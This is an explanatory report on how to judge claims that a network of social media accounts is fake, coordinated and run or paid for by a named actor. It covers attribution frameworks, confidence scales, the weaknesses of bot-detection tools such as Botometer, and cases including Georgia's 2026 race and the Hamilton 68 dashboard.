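# Evidence standards for attributing coordinated inauthentic behavior to a specific actor

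## What a claim about a bot army asserts

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Attributing such a network means naming, on stated evidence, the person or organisation that runs it or pays for it. Platforms, academic researchers, journalists, intelligence agencies and courts all make these attributions, but they have different evidence and different views of how much is enough. Ordinary users make similar claims, mostly without evidence, when they call the other side's supporters bots.

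One such accusation spread on X in October 2026. The White House had posted about criminal charges against 16 people for election crimes, and users remarked on how few supporters replied. Drone strikes had just shut down data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and some users claimed that the president's supporters had been Russian bots that went down with the servers. Raw Story, in *'They’re all gone!' White House 'bot' supporters AWOL* (2026), sorted the 176 most relevant replies and found 138 against the White House, 19 for it and 19 that fitted neither group. Raw Story also noted that the posts making the claim, some from accounts with very large followings, were not evidence that it was true.

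The tally also does little to support the accusation, because it covers only one post, and showing a drop in support would require a matching count from before the strikes. Automated traffic from Yandex's network did fall to almost nothing at about that time. But Yandex runs a search engine, whose crawlers also generate automated traffic, and a traffic total does not show whether any of it came from accounts posting on X.

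### Five claims in one accusation

Taken apart, "their supporters are a bot army" asserts up to five things:

1. The accounts are fake.
2. They are coordinated.
3. A particular operator runs them.
4. A particular sponsor directs or pays that operator.
5. The accounts had an effect on what people thought or did.

People tend to offer evidence for one of these claims and then talk as if they had established the rest, but any of them can be true while the next is false. Someone who invents a name and a photograph to argue with strangers about taxes runs a fake account without coordinating with anyone. Fan clubs and party volunteers coordinate openly, agreeing on a hashtag and a time and then posting at once under their own names. From outside, their burst of posts can look much like automated posting.

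Investigators can find that accounts are fake and coordinated without knowing who runs them. Before the 2026 election for governor of Georgia, a company studied the online conversation about the race. It classified as many as one in four replies on X as inauthentic during some periods, including debate week, and found signs of coordination in hundreds of accounts, WSB-TV reported in *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). The company's findings do not establish who was behind the accounts. The suspect accounts also attacked both candidates, which makes it awkward for either campaign to blame the other.

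In an Israeli case from September 2026, FakeReporter, a group that investigates malicious activity online, alleged that more than 100 accounts had worked together against rivals of Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister. It said that many of the posts appeared close together in similar wording, and that some accounts used AI-generated faces and identities. It also alleged a link to a consulting firm that worked on the campaign of Ben-Gvir's party. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir allegedly linked to bot army attacking his political rivals*, nobody had confirmed a direct connection between the firm and the accounts, and Ben-Gvir denied the allegations. The evidence for coordination is fairly specific, but the claim about who ran the accounts is still unconfirmed. Even if the firm did run them, that would not show that the party ordered or paid for the work, since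 the firm could have acted for another client or on its own initiative.

Even in a well-studied case, an operation's sponsor can remain uncertain after its operator is known. The Internet Research Agency was a "troll farm" in St. Petersburg whose staff posted under false identities. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, note that the Russian government did not own the agency, though the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. Its alleged owner was Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman reportedly close to President Putin, and this arrangement let Putin distance himself from the agency.

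Of the claims made about an operation, people most often take for granted that it had an effect. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that a hostile actor had set up to bring about a demonstration, and hundreds of real people had signed up to take part. Pamment and Smith do not count the demonstration as the operation's effect, because those people already cared about the issue. They would look instead at how the operation skewed the debate or put false information into it, which is much harder to measure than sign-ups. Visible numbers are a poor guide to effect because operators can fake them. Bloomberg reported in October 2026, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts before the US midterm elections. Fake engagement is also cheap. Researchers at NATO's Strategic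 Communications Centre of Excellence once bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and reported them to the platforms, and 80% of the accounts were still active a month later.

### Bots, fake accounts and Meta's definition

A bot is an account that software runs. It isn't necessarily fake, since a seismology institute can openly run a bot that posts earthquake readings. A fake account has a false identity, and either a person or software can run it. The Internet Research Agency's staff were people, so "bot army" was the wrong name for them, and testing for automation would have been a poor way to identify their accounts.

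The operator is whoever runs the accounts, and the sponsor is whoever directs or pays the operator. They can be the same body, as when a ministry has its own staff run the accounts. "Influence operation" is a wider term for any organised, usually covert attempt to shape what an audience thinks or does, with or without fake accounts.

CIB is narrower than all this, and its meaning has changed. As worded in November 2026, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines inauthentic behavior as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same person or people control. CIB is a "particularly sophisticated" form of this, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Meta calls it foreign interference when the operators are in a different country from their audience.

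Meta's definition of CIB requires common control, so it excludes the fan club with its hashtag, however closely the members coordinate. An earlier version required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" and had a separate category, government interference, for CIB attributable to a government. Meta has since dropped both. Under the current text, a network with a purely commercial motive could qualify, and Meta can remove a network for CIB without deciding who sponsored it or whether anyone believed it. A takedown under this policy therefore supports the claims about fakeness and coordination. For other claims, a reader has to look at what else Meta has published about the case.

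### The evidence matrix

Methods for attributing influence operations came from cybersecurity, where intruders leave code and server logs behind. Influence operations leave less distinctive traces because they take place in public argument, where genuine people repeat and add to the same material. Facebook set out an attribution method in 2018, but the field still had little common vocabulary for comparing attributions. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports from 24 organisations and proposed a vocabulary that sorts evidence by kind and by source.

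| Source | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence | Legal and ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Account and page activity, cross-posting, sharing, follower networks | Content, narratives, language, political setting, who benefits | Risk of litigation, research ethics, personal danger to the investigator |
| Proprietary | Data from a platform's internal systems | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus data on earlier takedowns | Political and commercial interests, data protection |
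| Classified | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant | The same, plus intercepts and human sources | The same, plus secret geopolitical assessments | Strategy towards the actor, political interests, data protection |

The columns of the matrix support different claims. Behavioural evidence is best suited to showing coordination. Technical evidence is usually what ties accounts to an operator, since it concerns who registered, logged in or paid. Contextual evidence can help identify the sponsor by suggesting who benefits, but it is the easiest kind to misread, because several countries may want the same outcome and an operator can make an operation look like somebody else's. Microsoft, in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), warns that states have already run such "false flag" efforts. The matrix has no column for effect. An analyst can use contextual evidence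 to work out what effect an operator intended, but that doesn't establish what effect the operator achieved.

Anyone can use the evidence in the open row, including journalists, academics, campaigners and intelligence agencies. Platforms, private intelligence companies, data brokers and cybersecurity firms hold the proprietary row, but each sees only its own part. A platform, for example, has login records for its own service but may know nothing of the same operator's accounts elsewhere. Governments hold the classified row and can obtain proprietary evidence with a warrant. Investigative journalists sometimes buy or receive leaked phone or passport data, but a typical outside researcher has only the open row.

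Pamment and Smith give three invented cases to show how to fill in the cells. In the first, a journalist finds a closed group that mixes vaccine disinformation with sound health advice and joins it under a false name. Searches on the members' usernames lead to a web domain owned by a public relations company, whose website mentions a relevant contract. Pamment and Smith rate the open technical evidence high and the behavioural and contextual evidence medium. They also note that joining the group may have broken the platform's rules. In the second, the platform itself spots dozens of accounts that one user created systematically, and can attribute them with high confidence from its own records. The research team it alerts can find only public examples of the posts. In the third, an intelligence agency can tie an actor to the activity but cannot reveal how without losing its access to the actor's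 computers.

The research team in the platform case has what Pamment and Smith call an inherited attribution, meaning one taken from someone else without independent proof. This is common: of the 59 reports they reviewed, 26 cited an attribution that others had made, ten added their own evidence to one, 19 made an attribution themselves, and four made none. When a platform, a research group and a newspaper all name the same culprit, they may therefore be relying on a single finding.

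The legal and ethical column differs from the other three because it concerns whether and how to make an attribution public. A platform may weigh the risk of losing access to a country's market, and a government may weigh the risk to its sources or diplomacy. In April 2020, for example, the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a paper on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing, although the paper only summarised existing research. Hedling and Ördén (2025) argue in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* that studies of how to deter disinformation tend to copy their view of attribution from cyber deterrence, and so overlook the politics of naming an actor. Because these pressures can keep an attribution from being published, the lack of one is weak evidence that an actor is innocent. Russia dominates the published attributions that Pamment and Smith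 counted, and they doubt that the count reflects the real distribution of threats. Investigators know Russian methods well, and naming Russia has become politically easy.

Microsoft adopted the matrix in January 2023 without the classified row. *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, from Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute, presented an updated version as part of an EU research project. A team that included both original authors tested the approach on Russian operations against Ukraine.

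### How precise an attribution is

That test, by Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, for NATO's centre and its Ukrainian counterpart, lists four levels of precision:

- **Actors based in a country.** The investigator knows only the territory from which the operation ran.
- **Individuals associated with an organisation.** The investigator can name, for instance, a foreign military, without knowing whether its people acted on government policy.
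- **An organisation associated with a country or acting on its behalf.** There is a documented tie, such as a procurement contract.
- **Named individuals who work for an organisation on behalf of a country.** The investigator knows who did the work and under whose authority.

"Actors based in Russia" therefore asserts much less than "Russia", though headlines often swap one for the other. The first two levels concern only the operator. The third introduces a sponsor, but even there "associated with" is much weaker than "acting on behalf of". Platforms choose such wording with some care. Pamment and Smith looked at 520 entries in Disinfodex, a public database of takedowns, and found a clear attribution in about two thirds, some of them qualified by phrases like "individuals associated with". It is often unclear exactly what the platform means by that phrase. They are more critical of "Kremlin-backed",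 which can mean anything from sharing the Kremlin's opinions to being on its payroll.

### Degrees of state responsibility

A claim that a state is the sponsor also needs a scale for how involved the state was. The usual one, from cyber conflict, is the ten-stage spectrum of state responsibility in Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012). Healey argued that analysts had become fixated on tracing the attacking machines, when policymakers often care more about "who is to blame?" than "who did it?". Smith and colleagues applied the spectrum to influence operations and asked what evidence each stage would need.

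| Stage | What the state does | What an analyst would look for |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the operation | Official action against it |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Would stop it but lacks the laws, skills or tools | Willingness without means |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and takes no official action | Knowledge and inaction |
| State-encouraged | Leaves control to third parties but encourages them as policy | Officials who repeat the narratives; a fit with state aims |
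| State-shaped | Leaves control to third parties but gives some support | Informal contact, shared events or board seats; narratives that shift when official ones do |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them, often covertly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| State-ordered | Uses proxies to run the operation on its behalf | Proof of direct command, large resources |
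| State-rogue-conducted | Its officials run the operation without its approval | Proof that nobody sanctioned it |
| State-executed, state-integrated | Runs the operation directly with its own staff and resources | Government control, personnel and infrastructure |

The top of the scale fits influence operations badly. A government can outlaw hacking, but Smith and colleagues ask how a liberal democracy could stop influence operations from leaving its territory without restricting speech. Telling the middle stages apart mostly requires evidence that outsiders cannot get. Public posts can show that an operation's narratives track official ones, but contracts and orders are seldom public, so an investigator using only open sources will struggle to establish any stage beyond "state-shaped".

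Their worked example has this limit. The operation spread stories about Ukrainian corruption between July and December 2023. The analysts collected over 130,000 messages and grouped some of them into 86 incidents. In a subset of 50 incidents, Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes of each other. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 near-identical comments under Ukrainian news posts, and the comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Smith and colleagues judged the operation "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia, with high confidence, but acknowledged having no payment records or contracts.

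The evidence of coordination is good. The upper end of the state rating looks less secure, since the team acknowledges that most of the proof for "state-coordinated" is of a kind it lacked. Some of the contextual evidence is also circular. The team classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because their narratives agreed with Kremlin propaganda, then counted that agreement as a sign of state involvement. The timing of the messages and the comment templates do not have this problem. The terminology is also inconsistent, since the conclusions place the same operation between state-shaped and "state-directed", which is not a stage on the scale.

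### Confidence levels

The last part of an attribution is a rating of how well the evidence supports it. Microsoft takes its three levels from the US intelligence community:

- **High confidence** generally means that the judgement rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement. It "does not indicate a fact or a certainty", and it still carries a risk of being wrong.
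- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- **Low confidence** means that the information is questionable or implausible, too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid analysis, or that the sources themselves raise serious doubts.

Microsoft also asks its analysts to write "probably" and "likely", and to say they "assess" or "judge" something instead of stating it as fact. "High confidence" does not correspond to any legal standard of proof.

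These levels grade the evidence, and Microsoft attaches no percentages to them. Smith and colleagues do, but not quite consistently. Their comparison of scales lists five tiers for Microsoft, which uses three. It also puts "high confidence" at 60 to 79 out of 100 and "very high" at 80 and above, yet they rate the corruption case "high" at 80% or more. A reader who sees "high confidence" in a newspaper cannot tell whether it means three chances in five or nine in ten unless the investigators define their terms. Smith and colleagues say the choice of scale matters less than an explicit definition of each grade.

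They also recommend giving a range when a single score would hide differences within a network. An analyst may be highly confident that a state runs its own official account but only moderately confident about the anonymous accounts that repeat it. The same care applies across the five claims. In the Ben-Gvir case, similar wording posted within short periods could justify a fairly confident judgement that the accounts were coordinated, but it would be very little evidence that a party paid for the coordination.

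## Judging accounts one at a time

Many bot accusations start when a user looks at a stranger's name, picture and posts and decides that no real person is behind them. The user is judging the first of the five claims, usually in the narrower form that software runs the account. Studies have measured how accurately people and detection software make this judgement, and both make enough mistakes that a verdict on a single account is weak evidence.

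### Do people take their opponents for bots?

People may call an account a bot simply because they disagree with it. To test this, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, showed 151 participants 24 Twitter profiles and asked whether a person or a bot ran each one. The team invented the profiles so that differences in likes or follower counts would not sway the answers. Some profiles looked human, some looked like bots and some were ambiguous. Each kind included profiles that agreed with the participant's politics and profiles that opposed them.

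Participants could generally tell the human-looking profiles from the bot-like ones, but the main prediction failed. Wischnewski (2022) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media*, that whether a profile agreed with participants made no significant difference overall to how human they rated it. The bias appeared only among younger participants who had come across social bots before and spent more time on social media. They rated profiles that agreed with them as more human and opposing profiles as more bot-like. An effect found only in a subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect across all participants would have been.

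Summaries of the result tend to leave this out. In its press release, the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) said that supporters of the Democratic president tended to be suspicious of Republican content, and vice versa. The thesis abstract also describes the bias as general. Wischnewski also suggests that "bot" may have become an insult, in which case some people who use it don't believe that software runs the account.

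Other studies found a broader bias. The thesis cites an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues in which people saw accounts from the other side as more bot-like than accounts from their own. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of the American electorate, first surveyed 452 Twitter users, who tended to blame the dangers of bots on their political opponents. Another 619 people then sorted human profiles from bot profiles, and the researchers concluded that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

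This partisan bias could mean that people are worse at telling bots from humans on the other side, or that they are equally good at it but need less evidence to call an account a bot. Either way, an accusation from a political opponent gives a third party little evidence about the account.

### Spotting accounts that software writes

Wischnewski's bot profiles were meant to look like bots, which a competent operator would avoid. Language models have made this easier by writing fluent posts in any style. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants read a social media discussion that they knew included both people and bots, and tried to identify the bots' posts. They were right only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was also 42% in an earlier experiment by Radivojevic and colleagues, in which participants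 could interact with the other accounts. Language models have improved a good deal since then.

A longer test used bots that adapted to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 225 Americans joined a purpose-built social network for five days. The network also had 80 bot accounts, which ran four campaigns, one for a wealth tax. The software behind the bots learned by trial and error, using a score that rose when they won followers or shifted opinions and fell when a detector suspended an account. Each day the participants reported the accounts they suspected, without being told whether they were right.

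Only 86 of the participants were active. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, combine the share of their reports that were correct with the share of bots they caught. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44. Someone who reported all 305 accounts on the network as bots would have scored about 0.42.

Native English speakers did much better than other participants (0.52 against 0.15), perhaps because they knew more about the American issues under discussion. People aged 35 and over did better than younger ones (0.57 against 0.34). The differences by education were even larger, but one of the two groups had only 14 members. La Gatta and colleagues also found that combining people's reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than either alone.

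According to a review of earlier research, typically fewer than half of the accounts people call bots are bots. Experience with social media does not reliably improve people's judgment and may make them overconfident.

The clues people use to identify bots can mislead them. Twitter's *How do you tell if someone on Twitter is a person or a robot?* told users not to assume that an account with a peculiar name is a bot. Twitter's own reviewers had to distinguish automated accounts from people paid to behave like bots and from people who merely resemble bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), a study of accounts people submitted to a bot-checking website, warns that even describing what attracts suspicion could make users more suspicious of ordinary people with the same visible traits.

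### How software turns an account into a score

That website was Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that became the usual way for social scientists to count bots on Twitter. It is a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from examples that already carry a label. It works in four steps:

1. The developers collect accounts that somebody has labelled "bot" or "human".
2. The program converts each account into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. They cover the profile, the account's contacts, the timing of its posts and its language.
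3. It builds a large set of decision trees from these examples. Each tree asks a series of questions about the features and then votes "bot" or "human".
4. For a new account, it fetches the 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mention the account, computes the same features, and counts the votes. The result is a score between 0 and 1, which the website shows on a scale from 0 to 5.

An account with a Botometer score of 0.7 resembles the labelled bots more than an account with a score of 0.3 does, but the score doesn't mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To get a probability, Botometer has to combine the score with an assumption about how common bots are, which its developers set at 15%. Researchers who want to count bots usually skip this step and call every account above a chosen threshold a bot.

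The score can be no better than the labels in its training data, and some of these were poor. Gallwitz and Kreil traced their origins in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022). In 2019 the training data contained 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 "humans". The largest group of "bots" came from a collection of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, which the researchers who collected them had never claimed were automated. Laypeople labelled many of the other accounts by hand. Some were labelled bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly.

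Researchers who lack reliable labels may want to train classifiers on the public's accusations instead. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, in *You Are a Bot!*, studied how such accusations developed on Twitter with this use in mind. If people accuse their opponents more readily than their allies, the classifier will copy that bias.

Weak labels are hard to notice because classifiers score nearly perfectly on the collections they were trained on. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, showed that a few simple rules about a handful of features do almost as well on most of these collections. Classifiers trained on one collection, or on several together, perform poorly on a new one. For example, if all the bots in a collection came from one spam network and all the humans from a list of journalists, one feature might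 separate the two groups perfectly and be useless anywhere else. According to *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026), the problem persists and language models have made it worse.

Botometer's developers accept the point about transfer. Their guide *Social Bots* (2023) says the best solution is to label accounts from the discussion under study and train a classifier on them. It adds that this is often not feasible, and recommends an existing tool such as Botometer as the next best option.

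### Why a good detector can be wrong about most accounts it flags

Even a classifier with sound labels gives misleading results when fake accounts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones will flag 45 fake accounts and 95 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
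| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 140 accounts, but only 45 of them, about 32%, are fake. A researcher who counts every flagged account as fake will report that 14% of accounts are fake when the true figure is 5%. The detector's error rate for genuine accounts is fairly low, but it still flags many of them because there are 19 times as many genuine accounts as fake ones. Twitter's own estimate of its share of bots was also around 5%.

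In general, the share that a detector flags is

flagged share = catch rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

where the false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags. If both rates are known, the formula also works backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. A biased count is still usable if somebody has measured the error rates on similar accounts. Without those rates, the true figure could be almost anything.

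### Tests on accounts of known identity

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured Botometer's error rates on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify. The accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that were mostly self-declared, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. A script collected the scores every day for three months in 2019.

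One measure of a bot-detection tool is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.85 on all the accounts together, 0.93 when the humans were American politicians, and 0.77 when they were German politicians.

They then adjusted the mix so that 15% of accounts were bots, the developers' own estimate for Twitter, and applied a threshold of 0.76 that a well-known German study had used. Of the accounts above the threshold, 59% were bots and 41% were people. The tool missed about 80% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the people, so out of 1,000 accounts with 150 bots, it would flag roughly 30 bots and 21 people. A researcher would undercount bots this time, reporting 5% instead of 15%. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of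 the flagged accounts would be bots. With the German politicians as the human group, only about 24% of the flagged accounts were bots even when the mix contained 15%.

The scores also changed. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A screenshot of one account's score on one day is therefore poor evidence about that account.

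Gallwitz and Kreil also looked for real bots among the accounts that published studies had counted as bots, but they began, like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, with known humans. In April 2018, Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual threshold of 0.5. In May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, and they suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the good result that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got for American politicians that spring is weak evidence of how accurate Botometer is for other people. Botometer still did badly on other groups in May 2019, flagging 12% of Nobel laureates, 18% of Reuters journalists and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also scored 61% of the bots in one public collection as human.

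Gallwitz and Kreil next tested a study by Keller and Klinger, who had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German parties on Twitter, or about 83,000 accounts, were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil could not get the list of those accounts, so they repeated the procedure in 2019 with the same threshold, and Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts, taken at regular intervals from the whole list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. Others had been inactive for a long time or had posted a score from a mobile game.

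The test shows how easily the method labels quiet users as bots. It does not directly refute the 2017 figure, because the 2019 run flagged a share five times as large and clearly did not reproduce the original list.

Their third test avoids that weakness, because a team led by Adam Dunn gave them its data. Dunn's team had studied vaccine-related tweets and counted 197,971 bots among about five million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account on the bot list, 132 in all, and could examine 121 of them. They judged that people ran 116 of these with no sign of automation. Many used their real names, and they included paediatricians and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had entered the study because they retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations". The other five used some automation, for purposes such as advertising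 research jobs, and none of them spread criticism of vaccines.

Eleven accounts no longer existed, and bot accounts are more likely than human ones to disappear. Even if all eleven were bots, 88% of the sample would still be human.

### The dispute over what the tests prove

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that Botometer and similar tools are probably of no use for estimating how common bots are. Their theoretical argument is that the method is circular. An ideal classifier labels an account with features x as a bot when

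P(bot) × P(x | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(x | human)

P(bot), the share of bots among all accounts, is what the researcher wants to find out. Moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the assumed value of P(bot), so researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. The argument is sound for studies that only pick a threshold and count the accounts above it. It is less damaging to a study that also checks a random sample by hand, because the researcher then knows the error rates and can correct the count.

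Some studies have checked Botometer's results. One team that studied arguments about masks examined 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Another team found only one automated account among 68 that Botometer had flagged.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians whom Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted as errors might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. The developers also released a new version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge performs better, though they say it is still unclear what type of bot the tool identifies.

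The developers replied to the broader attack that critics choose small sets of accounts on which the error rate is high and then argue that no detection tool works. That is a fair objection to the tests on Nobel laureates and news agencies, but not to the vaccine sample, which was drawn at fixed intervals from a list used in a published study.

The developers recommend comparing the scores of whole groups, such as people who tweet about different topics, instead of classifying individuals. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against even group comparisons, because their groups produced differently shaped scores when the proportion of bots was the same. In *Bot, or not?*, Martini, Samula, Keller and Klinger (2021) applied three detection methods to 122,884 Twitter users in five political discussions and found that the share of bots depended strongly on the method. The threshold also affected the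 results when the developers compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares. The cryptocurrencies had more tweets from likely bots at a threshold of 0.5, but Apple had more at 0.7.

Gallwitz and Kreil also say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, but their evidence cannot support a general denial that such bots exist. They examined only accounts that Botometer had flagged, and a well-made fake would probably have a low score. Their definition also requires automation, so it leaves out fake accounts that people run, such as those of the Internet Research Agency. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) attributes the field's seemingly irreconcilable findings to conceptual confusion of this sort, biased citation and weak methods.

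Both sets of critics recommend that researchers check flagged accounts by hand and publish the list of accounts so that others can check too. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser would keep Botometer as one step in that process. They also see promise in methods for analyzing how groups of accounts behave together.

### One in four replies in Georgia

The company Cyabra classified as many as one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor as inauthentic. According to WSB-TV, Cyabra saw signs of coordination in accounts that posted within seconds of one another and responded to the same conversations. WSB-TV's report does not explain how Cyabra decided that an account was inauthentic, and gives no error rate.

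The missing error rate makes a large difference. Suppose Cyabra's method catches 90% of inauthentic replies and flags 25% of all replies. The estimated share of inauthentic replies then depends on how often the method flags genuine ones.

| Genuine replies wrongly flagged | True share of inauthentic replies | Flagged replies that are really inauthentic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 97% |
| 5% | 24% | 85% |
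| 10% | 19% | 68% |
| 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

These error rates are illustrations, and Cyabra's real rate may be low. But the false positive rates in the academic tests ranged from a few percent to nearly half, depending on whose accounts the researchers tested, so a reader can't assume that Cyabra's is low. People who reply to politicians during a debate also post unusually often and quickly, and in the mask study the people Botometer wrongly flagged included many who just tweeted a lot.

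The headline figure has other limits. "As many as" one in four is the highest share in any period Cyabra examined, so the usual share was lower. The figure also counts replies, and a few very active accounts could have written many of them, so it does not mean a quarter of the people who replied, let alone a quarter of either candidate's supporters.

Even if the figure is exactly right, it does not identify an operator, and Cyabra did not determine whether the accounts were in the United States or abroad. Rajiv Garg, an Emory University professor whom WSB-TV interviewed, said that such accounts cost pennies to run and that an operation may only want to create division. That possible motive would fit a foreign government as well as a domestic prankster, so it does not help to identify the operator. Attacks on both candidates could also have come from two unconnected groups, or from genuine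 critics of each.

### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard meant to track Russian influence operations. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. It displayed the hashtags and topics that a group of more than 600 Twitter accounts was promoting. Reporters, commentators and some politicians took it as a live feed of Russian bots, but inclusion in the group did not establish that an account was a bot or who operated it.

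The alliance did not publish the list of accounts. According to the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, Twitter identified the accounts itself, about 644 of them. The Federalist's *Twitter, Media, and Democrats Are All Guilty in the Hamilton 68 Scandal* (2023) quotes an internal assessment that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The Minster Community Post reported that Yoel Roth, who ran Twitter's trust and safety team, wrote in January 2018 that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". He proposed telling the alliance that if it did not release the list, Twitter would.

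Twitter did not carry out the threat. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, attributes this to a wish to play "the long game", and the Minster Community Post mentions internal worries about taking on a politically connected organisation. According to The Twitter Files, Emily Horne, a communications executive at Twitter, urged scepticism and wrote that the dashboard was, as far as she could tell, the only source for the stories. Many news reports therefore rested on one list that readers could not inspect.

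The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023 and called the dashboard a scam. He wrote that, apart from a few accounts of the Russian broadcaster RT, the list was mostly ordinary Americans, Canadians and British people. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, he called the news coverage one of the great media frauds of all time.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in a statement to The Washington Times (2023) that its methodology never described the network as "Russian bots". According to its *Fact Sheet*, analysts began with networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations, and an algorithm then picked the most influential accounts in them. Nobody reviewed every account individually. While the dashboard was running, the alliance had said that some of the accounts were bots, some trolls and some real users, and that many were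 not in Russia. It also says that some of the people Taibbi called ordinary had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often retweeted.

Both sides agree that the list contained genuine Americans. The alliance's method made this almost inevitable, because an account that often shares Russian content may belong to an operation or to someone who likes the content, and a measure of sharing cannot tell them apart. The dashboard could show what people in that network were talking about, but not whether a given account was fake or run by anyone in Russia. The published caveats are a good defence against the charge of fraud, but a weaker defence for presenting the list as a window onto Russian influence operations, which invited the reading that the alliance then spent months correcting.

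Taibbi's account leaves out evidence of real Russian activity. In early 2018 the hashtag #releasethememo called for the publication of a congressional memo, and news reports that relied on the dashboard linked it to Russia. Data that Twitter released about a year later contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts the company tied to foreign information operations, including some it tied to the Internet Research Agency. The alliance says its analysis at the time found that Russian-linked accounts made up "a very, very small percentage" of the activity. Russian accounts took part in the campaign, but there is no evidence that they were responsible for it.

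The alliance says it kept the names private to protect the people on the list from harassment. That is a serious objection to the critics' demand that researchers publish every account they flag, because publishing a list with these errors would have exposed hundreds of people to the accusation. But because the list was secret, only Twitter could check it, and Twitter kept its doubts mostly private for five years. After closing the dashboard, the alliance built a successor that follows only accounts that openly belong to governments or state media.

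## Detecting coordination from public posts

Many researchers look for coordination by comparing accounts with one another instead of judging them one at a time. An operator can make one fake account look convincing, but fifty accounts that all push the same message are harder to disguise because their similarities give them away. The method needs only public posts and works whether people or software run the accounts. It measures coordination directly, but whether it can also show that the accounts are fake, or who runs them, is much less certain.

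### From shared posts to a network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a procedure that many later studies follow in some form. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so they treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. In outline, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose a kind of action that an operator might have several accounts repeat, such as sharing the same link, posting the same image, using the same hashtags in the same order, or reposting the same post within seconds.
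2. Record which accounts did what, and drop accounts with too few actions to show a pattern.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Draw a network in which each account is a point and similar accounts have a tie between them, then delete the weak ties.
5. Use software to find the groups that remain connected, and read their posts to see what they are.

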